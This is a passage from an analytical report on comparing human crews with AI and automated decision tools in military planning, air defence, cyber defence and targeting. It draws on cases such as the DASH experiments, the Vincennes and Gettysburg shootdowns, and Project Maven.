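The data were also unfamiliar to the battle managers, who normally work on classified networks with real figures for each weapon. Certifying new software for those networks can take months, so the Air Force used unclassified approximations. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. Many operators forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools could use all of it throughout the test.

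Some of these conditions are fair, because wars do produce strange problems, tired staff and too much to read, and a tool that copes with them is worth having. But DASH 3 does not show how the same tool would compare with an experienced crew doing familiar work with figures the crew knows by heart, which is also a large part of what a headquarters does.

The winning company had also prepared its data much more thoroughly than a crew could. Its developers put all the figures into a common format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form their software could use. Nobody prepared the material for the people in a similar way, for instance by turning the 20 pages into a one-page table of weapons and ranges. Neither the 19 minutes nor the one minute includes the hours the developers spent on this work.

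Those hours matter less the more often a force can reuse the work. If preparation takes 60 hours and the software then saves 18 minutes on each problem, the force breaks even after 200 problems. A headquarters fighting a long campaign with the same weapons would reach that number quickly, but one that suddenly faces a new enemy might not, and would have to rely on data it had already prepared.

The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced weather problems by hand. Henley gives closed airfields and delays as examples. It is therefore unclear whether the 97 per cent figure covers the kind of mistake that Claude reported from DASH 2, such as choosing a weapon that cannot see through cloud.

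### Why the best of six tools is not the average tool

The 97 per cent is the score of one company's tool, and the Air Force gave no average for all six. If the other five had scored 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 per cent, the average would have been about 75. That is still higher than 48, but one plan in four would be bad instead of one in 33, and an officer would have to check the plans very differently.

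When the best tool is chosen after the test, its score also tends to overstate its ability, because the top score usually includes some luck, such as easier problems or a generous judge. If six tools each produce valid plans 70 per cent of the time and each is tested on 20 plans, the best of the six scores will on average be about 83 per cent.

Luck can't explain the whole gap in DASH 3. If all six tools had been no better than the people, who scored 48 per cent, the best tool would on average have scored about 62 per cent on 20 plans, and a score of 97 per cent would have been almost impossible. The winning tool was very probably better than those crews at those problems, though it might do somewhat worse on the next set.

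An air force choosing software has good reason to care about the best tool, since it would not buy the average one. But it should test that tool again on new problems and use the second score. It should also compare the best tool with the best crew. The 48 per cent appears to describe the operators as a group, and the best crew may have done much better.

### One step out of thirteen

Writing a course of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that a force can carry out. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners by itself.

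Even when software is highly accurate on each step, errors can add up quickly over a long series of steps. If software handled all 13 steps and got each one right 97 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors and nobody checking between steps, only about 67 per cent of plans would be free of mistakes. People who check between steps can raise that figure. Software could also lower it if a small early error makes every later step wrong.

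In May 2026 the Air Force began linking tools from different companies to carry out the functions of all three earlier sprints in sequence, in an experiment called MASH, the "multi" version of DASH. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, says in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but finished five or six in the same time with the software. His team had also had a week's practice by then, and he does not say how many of the plans were sound. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

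Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. It again compared runs with and without the companies' tools, and the rules of engagement changed while the crews worked. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley reports that the software freed some of the operators' attention, but gives no scores for speed or validity.

War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* uses the DASH 3 figures to argue for smaller headquarters, though it notes the winning company's data preparation and that the sprint was short. It proposes cutting the staff who produce information and keeping most of those who coordinate it and answer for it. It also warns that a headquarters can become fragile if it loses too much expertise.

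The DASH figures show that software can write drafts quickly once somebody has prepared the problem, but they cannot settle how far to cut staff. They leave open how many experienced planners a headquarters needs to catch bad drafts, and where those planners will come from if nobody learns the work by writing drafts. War on the Rocks proposes trying out different staff designs in one real headquarters first, which would be a better guide than a two-week sprint.

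Reports on these experiments also use the loop labels confusingly. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media about a move from "human-in-the-loop" to "human-on-the-loop", but he used "human-on-the-loop" to mean that the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations while a person makes the final decision. In the usual sense, that person is still in the loop. The change he described is real, but it is in how much of the thinking the computer does before the person gets involved.

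### Dogfights

The tests with pilots are older than those with planners, and they measure skill in air combat. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials, in which programs fought each other in simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

The fights were at close range and allowed only guns. The program was given the other aircraft's exact position at all times, while the pilot had to look for his opponent through a virtual reality headset. The program also made head-on gun attacks, which American pilots avoid in training because they risk a collision. The result was good evidence that software could outfly a person when it had perfect information and faced no physical danger, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a real fight, where sensors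 fail and the other side tries to hide.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the software off, which put them on the loop. DARPA reported that they never needed to switch it off during the dogfights but did not disclose who won.

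The safety pilots' inactivity is encouraging evidence that the software flew safely in those tests, because it suggests that the software kept to the required limits on speed, height and distance. It does not show that the software fought better than a person. It is also weak evidence about how well people supervise such software, since nothing tested whether the safety pilots could have stepped in on time.

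The War Zone reports that in other DARPA tests, which put AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Nobody can tell whether he was right to do so without knowing what the assistant would have done. A comparison would miss this problem if its designers assumed that pilots will use whatever they are given.

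Dogfighting is close to the best case for a machine, because a pilot has to adjust the controls many times a second and both aircraft keep reacting to each other. But these tests began after somebody had decided to fight, so the software did not have to judge whether the other aircraft was hostile or whether shooting it down would serve any purpose.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these tests shows whether people have become the weakest part of such systems, as the Air Force's 2010 study forecast. A test that could show this would compare people alone, the machine alone, and people using the machine on the same problems. The third group is essential because people may greatly improve a machine's results, leave them unchanged or make them worse.

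A test that compares only "people" with "people plus machine" can hide the fact that the machine does better alone. Suppose people alone produce 60 valid plans in 100 and the machine alone produces 90. When people check the machine's plans, they correct 6 of its 10 errors but spoil 8 valid plans, leaving 88 valid. The test would show a gain of 28 plans over people alone, but not that the machine did slightly better without them. If people corrected the same 6 errors and spoiled only one valid plan, the total would be 95, and there would be a strong case for keeping the human check.

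The test should also cover whole decisions, from the first report to the order and its simulated results. A tool that saves 18 minutes on one step may not make the strike any earlier if the crew then waits 20 minutes for a tanker aircraft.

The organisers would need to plant errors in the machine's output, because a good tool makes too few of its own to show whether people catch them. At 97 per cent validity, it would take more than 3,300 plans to produce 100 errors. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, such as a plan to use an infrared weapon under cloud, and the crews must not know how many there are. The test would also need enough errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If a crew catches 5 out of 10, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent, while catching 50 out of 100 narrows the range to about 40 to 60 per cent. A later section, "Why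 people miss the errors of the machines they supervise", discusses the causes.

Judges should score the plans without knowing who produced them. The plans should all be in the same format, because a judge who sees ten neatly ranked options will guess where they came from. Judges should score whether a plan could work, how good it is, and how much harm its errors would do. A plan that wastes a missile and a plan that hits a friendly aircraft are both invalid, but the second does more harm.

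The remaining requirements address weaknesses in DASH. Half the crews should use the software first, so that practice does not inflate its results. The developers should finish their tools before they see the test problems, and the organisers should record everyone's preparation time. The problems should include familiar ones, with the real weapons data on a classified network. The report should give the score of every tool and every crew. Such a test would cost more than a two-week sprint, but much less than reorganising a headquarters because of a wrong result.

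None of the Air Force's accounts of its 2026 experiments describes such a test, and the next public contest between military staff and AI has a different aim. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports plans for Marines and members of other services to play against an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and aircraft carrier groups. Unlike the problems in DASH 3, the adversary can respond to what the players do, which makes the contest more like war. A language model will help the players review their games afterwards. To learn whether people and AI decide better together, the organisers would need to add teams that use AI during games, and some games in which AI plays both sides.

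## Decisions with too little time for a person to act

The planners in the DASH experiments took 16 to 19 minutes over a plan, and nothing would have hit them if they had taken 30. For the crew of a ship under missile attack, distance and speed set the deadline. The decision window is:

decision window = (detection range − last useful intercept range) ÷ closing speed − system delays

The detection range is the missile's distance when the radar first detects it. The last useful intercept range is the closest point at which shooting it down still protects the ship, because wreckage from a nearer hit may still strike the ship. System delays are the seconds a person cannot use because the radar has to confirm that it is tracking a real object, the launcher has to fire, and the interceptor has to reach the missile.

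A missile that skims the sea stays behind the curve of the Earth until late in its flight. A radar 20 metres above the water first sees a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship in 93 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes 31 seconds. The crew has less time than this to act, because it must stop the missile before impact. If the ship must hit the missile at least 4 km away and delays add up to 12 seconds, the crew has about 68 seconds to decide against the slower missile and about 15 seconds against the faster one.

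| Situation | Window at 300 m/s | Window at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| First seen at 28 km | 68 seconds | 15 seconds |
| The same, keeping 10 seconds for a second shot | 58 seconds | 5 seconds |
| First seen at 14 km, one shot | 21 seconds | None |
| First seen at 100 km by a radar aircraft, one shot | 308 seconds | 95 seconds |

The situation in the third row can happen even to a ship with an excellent crew. Engineers at Johns Hopkins University, quoted by CIMSEC, warned that reflections from land, sea and rain can cut the range at which a radar detects a missile. The fourth row shows that a navy can sometimes gain decision time by placing a radar higher, without changing anything about the operator.

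### How long people need

The fifth of a second that a person needs to press a button when a light comes on applies to a single light. If there are several lights, each with its own button, it takes longer. The British psychologist William Edmund Hick found in 1952 that the average time grows with the logarithm of the number of possible signals, n:

time = b × log₂(n + 1)

If the constant b in Hick's law is 0.2 seconds, a person takes 0.2 seconds to respond when there is one possible signal, 0.4 seconds when there are three and 0.6 seconds when there are seven. These times are tiny even beside a 15-second window, though writers on military speed sometimes cite the law as proof that people choose slowly. The law describes practised responses to signals that nobody could mistake. An operator looking at a symbol on a radar screen usually knows which button to press, but needs more time to work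 out whether the symbol is a missile.

The closest evidence on how much time a person needs comes from drivers who take back control of a self-driving car. According to a summary of this research by Americans for Responsible Innovation, people given less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of their surroundings. More time helps them up to about seven seconds, but adds little after that. The group also cites a combat identification finding that people were significantly worse at telling friend from foe when the positions they were shown were about ten seconds out of date. Based on both findings, it proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation and a lethal attack.

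Seven seconds is probably optimistic for a missile crew, because a screen of symbols is much harder to understand than the road a driver sees. Even so, a crew that needs seven seconds to understand the situation and five more to pass the order and press the key has only three of its 15 seconds left. It can approve a shot that looks right but has almost no time to investigate one that doesn't. Americans for Responsible Innovation would exempt weapons that intercept incoming munitions from its rule, since a compulsory delay could let those munitions through.

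### Weapons with more than one setting

Navies deal with such short reaction times by letting the crew choose in advance how much the machine will do. The US Navy built Aegis because its older weapons could not defend a group of ships against many anti-ship missiles attacking almost at once, according to CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*. Aegis combines radar, computers and missiles. NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys ships and their weapons, says it cuts the time from detection to engagement to seconds.

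When a person must approve each shot, an Aegis crew still has much to do. On the cruiser *Vincennes* in 1988, the missile supervisor asked the officer coordinating air defence to confirm the order aloud and then pressed a button marked "firing authorize", while the captain turned a firing key. When the system reacts automatically, the crew does its work beforehand. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ships' technical manuals, describes crews entering "doctrine", rules that select and adjust the combat system's automatic reactions. Doctrine is another form of the pre-set limits described in the first section. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Aegis uses fixed if-then rules, so engineers can at least trace why it reacted as it did.

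Phalanx is a gun that fires at missiles that have got past all other defences. In manual mode, its computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, according to Integrated Publishing, the computer chooses the target, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed the target. The operator can still order it to disengage. However, a missile 2 km away and moving at 900 metres per second will arrive in just over two seconds, so an operator who waits to see whether the computer has made a mistake will nearly always be too late to intervene. The useful decision is whether to use automatic mode at all, for instance while a friendly helicopter is coming in to land.

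On the day of the shoot-down, one of the *Vincennes*' two Phalanx guns was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on. The crew therefore had a gun that could fire by itself once somebody released the hold, alongside another weapon that needed several people's approval for every shot.

### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai with about 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the shootdown from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The testimony differs from the tapes, as the table shows. Times are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

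| Time | What the ship's computers recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, with a civilian transponder code | An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, the same civilian code | The identification supervisor announced a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain's air defence adviser told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
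| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain held fire; some operators thought the aircraft was descending |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of a descending, accelerating aircraft reached the captain late in this minute |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship fired two missiles |

The airliner was climbing normally the whole time, inside its assigned air corridor. It had left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable that the identification supervisor checked. The crew of the *Vincennes* warned it repeatedly by radio, but Fogarty thought its pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to be listening to the emergency frequency.

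The military code probably came from another aircraft. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner on his equipment as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds he left the equipment set to receive replies from the area around the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered. Aegis's own automatic interrogations received only the civilian code.

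The altitude error is harder to explain. An operator convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 kept reporting over the ship's internal voice circuit that it was descending. Medical officers who advised the inquiry suggested that stress had led him to fit what he saw to what he expected. Fogarty also allowed that the operator or his listeners might simply have confused range with altitude. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through 33 seconds after the missile struck it, as it fell into the sea.

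The small readouts at individual consoles showed the correct altitude, but the captain's air defence adviser didn't look at the one in front of him. The large screens the senior officers shared could not show altitude. The captain was also fighting a gun battle with Iranian speedboats, and one of his two main guns had jammed. He had turned the ship so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks.

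Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed how little time the captain had. The aircraft was closing at five to six miles a minute, so it took about 6.7 minutes to get from 47 miles away to the firing point at 10 miles. Roughly half that time had passed before the captain learned of a possible threat, about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent most of what remained on the boats. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, put the captain's own decision window at less than a minute.

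Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe doubted that it determined the decision to fire, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship, had come from an airfield the military also used, and was not answering. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also played down the crew's errors. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The timing supports Crist's view, since the captain had let the aircraft pass the 20-mile line and fired only after hearing that it was diving towards him, though he might have fired at 10 miles anyway.

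The recorded altitude rose by 1,140 feet between 16 miles and 12 miles, so anyone who took a moment to look at the readout twice would have seen that the aircraft was climbing. The crew had far longer than the five-second minimum discussed above, so that minimum would not have helped. They lacked someone free to compare the shouted reports with the screen. Time pressure made this problem more likely, but information and coordination failed first. The tapes are better evidence than Fogarty's finding that the crew was not negligent, because he worked on the staff of Crist, who commanded the operation.

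Fogarty noted that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Even so, letting the computer decide might not have saved the airliner, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and in automatic mode would have followed rules that the crew had written. If the crew had entered the rule they announced at 06:51, to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, Aegis would have launched the missiles more than a minute earlier. A rule that spared climbing aircraft with civilian codes would have saved the airliner, but it would also have given attackers an easy disguise, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes did transmit civilian codes.

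### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 about to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The *Gettysburg*'s crew believed the jet was one of the anti-ship cruise missiles that the Houthi movement in Yemen had been firing at the carrier's group. The jet's two crew members saw the cruiser's missile turn towards them and ejected. About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second jet. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

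If the jets had been cruise missiles, the *Gettysburg* would have had very little time to act, but the errors that led it to fire had built up over hours or weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's inquiry, reports that the data link between the ships and aircraft failed that evening from about six until just after nine. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had also broken down repeatedly, and according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew on duty did not know it wasn't working. They thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, so when two more objects labelled "unknown" came towards the carrier, an attack seemed the most likely explanation.

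The other checks were weak too. The *Gettysburg* was responsible for the group's air defence but had sailed with it on only seven of the previous 45 days, and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. Its radar coverage was reduced until shortly before the shots because its helicopter was landing. The radar aircraft overhead might have given more warning, but it had radar trouble.

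Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. An order in the first few seconds might have prevented the second shot, and a later one could still have protected other aircraft. The investigators held the commanding officer responsible and found his decision wrong given everything he could have known, though they described failures at many levels above and below him.

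The *Gettysburg* first lacked the right information, and coordination failed both before and after the shots. Speed mattered mostly because the crew had no time in the last minute to discover what they should have known at nine o'clock. Automatic fire would not have fixed this, because the ship's systems also lacked the facts that mattered. On the *Vincennes*, by contrast, the computers held the correct altitude and code, but the crew overlooked them. TWZ reports that the Navy found the identification fault on other ships as well, and has spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct Aegis's deficiencies.

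### Deadlines that commanders choose

A defender cannot control a missile's speed but can control much else about how long an operator has to decide. Asking what would happen if the operator waited another minute helps show whether a deadline is physical or chosen. The deadline is physical if a missile would hit the ship, but a commander has set it if a headquarters would strike 40 targets that day instead of 50.

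In many cases, the lack of time comes partly from events outside the operators' control and partly from earlier decisions. The crew of the *Vincennes* could not slow the airliner, but they had opened fire on the speedboats four minutes before it took off, and that fight took up much of the captain's attention. His superiors had also sent the ship into a narrow strait, where an aircraft from Bandar Abbas could be overhead within minutes of take-off. Crowe defended the decision on the grounds that Aegis was the best protection against Iran's shore-based missiles. But he acknowledged that Aegis loses much of its advantage close to an airfield, since a radar with a range of hundreds of miles is little help when an aircraft takes off 47 miles away.

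Planners can therefore change even an imposed deadline by moving the ship, adding a radar aircraft or telling airliners to fly higher, but they have to do so before the missile is in the air. Fogarty recommended that airliners cross the Gulf above 25,000 feet, where ships' crews would be unlikely to mistake them for attackers. A commander who has chosen a deadline can move it at any time, so such a deadline is a poor reason for taking the operator out of the decision.

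### Cyber defence, where mistakes can often be undone

The case for automatic response is strongest in computer networks. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. By the tracker's count, this average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to one minute by 2028. The article concludes that having a person review each repair may in some situations cause the defender to lose.

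The figures support that conclusion less well than they seem to. If attackers need a day, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a repair uses less than one per cent of that time. A backlog of repairs, or the time needed to test and install them on thousands of machines, is more likely to cause delay. If attackers needed only one minute, the reviewer would be too slow, but that figure is a projection from a few years of rapidly changing data.

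The argument for letting software act alone is much stronger once an intruder is already inside a network. A program that copies itself from one computer to the next can spread while an analyst is still reading the alert, but software can cut off the infected machine at once. If the software is wrong, someone can reconnect the machine. Suppose it cuts off 100 computers in a month, 90 of them by mistake, and each mistake takes an hour of the user's time. The ten real intrusions would each have spread to 20 more machines, each needing five hours of repair. The software wastes 90 hours and saves 1,000, despite an error rate that nobody would accept from a missile battery.

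This works only while the action is reversible. Reconnecting a ship's air defence computer takes a minute, but a missile may have arrived in the meantime. An intruder who learns what triggers the software can also set it off deliberately to shut down the defenders' network. Network managers can limit the damage by listing machines that the software must never disconnect without asking, and by capping how many it may disconnect at once. Striking back at the attacking computers could harm a third party, such as a hospital whose machines the attacker has taken over. The Cipher Brief likewise argues for separating reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from those that spread. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyber operations.

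### Nuclear launch

A nuclear launch is irreversible, and governments have said that people will make the decision even though they may have only minutes. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less if a submarine fires it from nearby. After detection, confirmation and a call to the president, perhaps ten minutes remain. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the US government promised to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

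Officers with ten minutes to decide, rather than the one minute the *Vincennes* captain had, can sometimes recognize a false alarm. In November 1979 American warning computers displayed a large Soviet attack because someone had fed them data from an exercise. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no sign of an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he reasoned, without sensor data to confirm it, that a real attack would hardly begin with five. Two cases are too few to show how reliably people catch such errors, and another officer might have passed Petrov's warning up the chain as genuine. But an automatic system that took the satellite reports as accurate would have treated the attack as real.

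The ten-minute limit is also partly a choice. It matters if a government wants to launch its land-based missiles before incoming ones destroy them. A government that relies on submarines hidden at sea can wait to see whether any warheads explode and still be able to retaliate. Supporters of early launch reply that an attack might kill the country's leaders or cut their links to the submarines, and that an enemy who expects this may be more tempted to strike first. That risk is real, but better communications and a clear line of succession can reduce it and give the person deciding more time. None of the commitments of 2022 and 2024 sets a minimum time for that decision.

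## More targets and data than people can review

Most of the work behind an air strike does not have to be done within seconds. An analyst looking for missile launchers may have an hour to study a satellite picture, but her headquarters receives more pictures than its analysts can review at that pace. More staff can solve that problem, so a force has to work out how many people it needs and what it loses if software does part of their job.

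### Why sensors outgrew analysts

A force can buy cameras faster than it can train people to watch the footage. One drone filming around the clock produces 168 hours of video a week, enough to occupy at least four analysts working forty-hour weeks, and the number of analysts needed grows in proportion to the number of drones. When the Pentagon started its main project on the problem in 2017, its intelligence staff already had more drone video than they could review by hand, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

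The data has also become more varied. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a platform from the American software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars, sound detectors, ships' identification signals and social media. To check whether different sources show the same truck, an analyst has to compare them in pairs, and the number of possible pairs grows from 10 with five sources to 190 with twenty.

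Armed forces have used decision-support systems since the 1970s. Engineers wrote the rules for the early ones by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from many examples. A trained system can pick out a tank in a video, search intercepted phone calls or draft a briefing. Wood and colleagues think that armed forces now collect so much data that such processing is increasingly unavoidable. They also warn that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without checking it, which is a reason for caution about many of the claims below.

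### How much a person can take in

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human senses gather about a billion bits of information per second, but that a person's overall throughput is only about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

Typing illustrates where the 10 comes from. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that researchers can estimate a typist's information rate from the number of characters typed per second and how unpredictable they are. A very fast typist presses about ten keys a second, and English is so repetitive that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. Only differences that change the text count, so pressing a key slightly harder or blinking between two keys adds nothing.

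The estimate therefore measures only how fast people turn what they perceive into choices that affect a task, and the brain does much more than that. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. This exception matters more for a pilot moving the controls than for an analyst deciding whether a truck is a launcher.

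The result also depends on how much the researcher treats as predictable. One study of 17 languages found that speech carries about 39 bits per second. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimates only 13 for English conversation, because its method accounts for listeners using context to guess what comes next. This threefold difference is small compared with a gap of a hundred million to one, so the basic finding still holds.

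But the finding is little help in deciding how many analysts to hire. Approving or rejecting a target is a choice between two options, so it contains at most one bit of information. At 10 bits per second, that would take a tenth of a second, and nobody can check a target that quickly. Nearly all the work is finding and weighing the evidence for the decision, so a headquarters can learn its review time only by observing analysts at work.

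### What the filter decides

People rely on filters even without computers. The human retina sends the brain only about ten million bits per second, and the brain ignores most of that. A person who misses something can look again, but an analyst can't do that with video that software never sent her.

Software usually reduces the material in three steps. It detects objects that might matter, ranks them by a score, and discards or hides those below some threshold. Suppose that a day's images contain 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them missile launchers, and that an analyst needs five minutes to check each vehicle the software shows her. The results at three thresholds might look like this:

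| Threshold | Vehicles shown | Launchers shown | Launchers discarded | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 70 | 30 | 12.5 hours |
| Medium | 400 | 90 | 10 | 33 hours |
| Low | 2,000 | 98 | 2 | 167 hours |

A headquarters with five analysts has 40 hours of analyst time a day, which is enough for the medium threshold but not the low one. Whoever chooses the medium threshold gives up ten launchers, probably without knowing it. The analysts will miss those ten even if they judge all 400 vehicles correctly. Checking a random tenth of the discarded vehicles would take another 80 hours and find one launcher on average.

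The commander in the example knows the numbers, but in a war they change with the place and the weather. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would not do well on pictures of Russia or Germany. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), American soldiers said they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and that developers then quickly improved it. Soldiers can notice such a change if they know roughly what the algorithm should find, but they are much less likely to notice it when the algorithm reports vehicles that nobody else has seen.

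When the list is long, how software ranks results matters as much as which ones it discards. Clearview AI, an American company that has offered its face-recognition software to Ukraine, claims to hold 10 billion images. If such software wrongly matched a face only once in ten million comparisons, a search of the whole collection would still return 1,000 wrong faces. A reviewer who looks only at the top five relies on the software to have ranked the rest correctly. An opinion article in War on the Rocks calls this kind of problem a "triage trap", because the software determines which options a commander sees.

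A filter also detects only what its designers built it to detect. Software that searches for launchers will not report that a building has become a school unless someone has designed it to do that too.

### Reviewers, review time and queues

Once software has produced its nominations (proposed targets), the number of reviewers needed depends, as before, on how many arrive and how long each check takes. For a headquarters that checks 1,000 a day, the review time makes an enormous difference:

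| Review time | Person-hours a day | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 86 seconds | 24 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |

War on the Rocks gets the 86 seconds by dividing 24 hours by the thousand strikes that the United States reportedly carried out against Iran in one day in 2026. A single team would have that long for each decision if it made them all one after another. Twenty teams working in parallel would have almost 29 minutes for each, and a team can check a fixed target weeks before the war begins. Nobody measured how long reviewers spent.

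Because nominations arrive in bunches, some would have to wait even with 63 reviewers. For one reviewer, with nominations arriving at random and reviews that vary in length, the standard formula is:

average time from arrival to decision = review time ÷ (1 − load)

A reviewer's load is the share of their time that reviews take up. If each review takes five minutes on average, a reviewer can handle at most 12 an hour. When 6 nominations arrive an hour, the load is 50 per cent and the average time from arrival to decision is 10 minutes. When 10.8 arrive an hour, the load is 90 per cent and the average rises to 50 minutes. Software that finds 80 per cent more targets has thus made the average time to a decision five times as long, and a launcher that stays put for only 20 minutes will often have gone before the reviewer decides.

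When 15 nominations arrive an hour, the reviewer's backlog grows by three each hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 24 are waiting, which is two hours' work.

Real headquarters do better than this if they take urgent cases first, and worse if nominations come in large batches. Still, a little spare staff helps a lot. By the same formula, when 10.8 nominations arrive an hour, adding a second reviewer to share the queue cuts the average time from 50 minutes to about six.

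Unfortunately, rushing reduces delays even more. A reviewer working alone who halves each check to two and a half minutes brings the average down to about four and a half minutes. Her commander can see that the queue has gone, but not which errors she missed. That pressure can shorten a reviewer's checks even if she is diligent and doesn't trust the software too much.

### Project Maven

In 2017 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, set up a team to bring artificial intelligence into military operations and put Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, in charge. The work became known as Project Maven. Its early algorithms searched drone video for people and vehicles.

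Google was the first large technology partner, but it withdrew in 2018 after protests over its part in targeting, and Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, that US forces began using the algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017.

During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that people watching the area had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review. By Shabibi's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but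 someone still had to judge, in the middle of a raid, whether the men in it were fighters.

Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven came into use, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. This is a reason to doubt claims of greater precision, but it doesn't show that the software caused the rise. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and the number of strikes that used Maven is still secret.

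The project grew from video analysis into the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that displays data from many sensors on one map, highlights possible targets and sends them for approval. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. About every 90 days, developers changed the software and soldiers tested it, first in simulations and later with live fire at practice targets.

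In a study of these exercises for a research centre at Georgetown University, Probasco reports that the corps, using the system, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US history. The corps did this with roughly 20 people, while the earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one exercise in June 2023. The study gives no figures for how many targets each cell handled, how quickly, or how many it got wrong. The two staffing numbers may not cover the same jobs, because the 2,000 staff who supported a cell are a wider group than the 20 people in one, and the smaller figure leaves out at least 21 companies that worked on the software. An exercise also has no real civilians, and its targets are much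 less likely to hide or shoot back. Maven quite plausibly saves a great deal of labour, since it replaces a lot of manual copying between systems, but the hundredfold saving is an impression from people who helped to build it.

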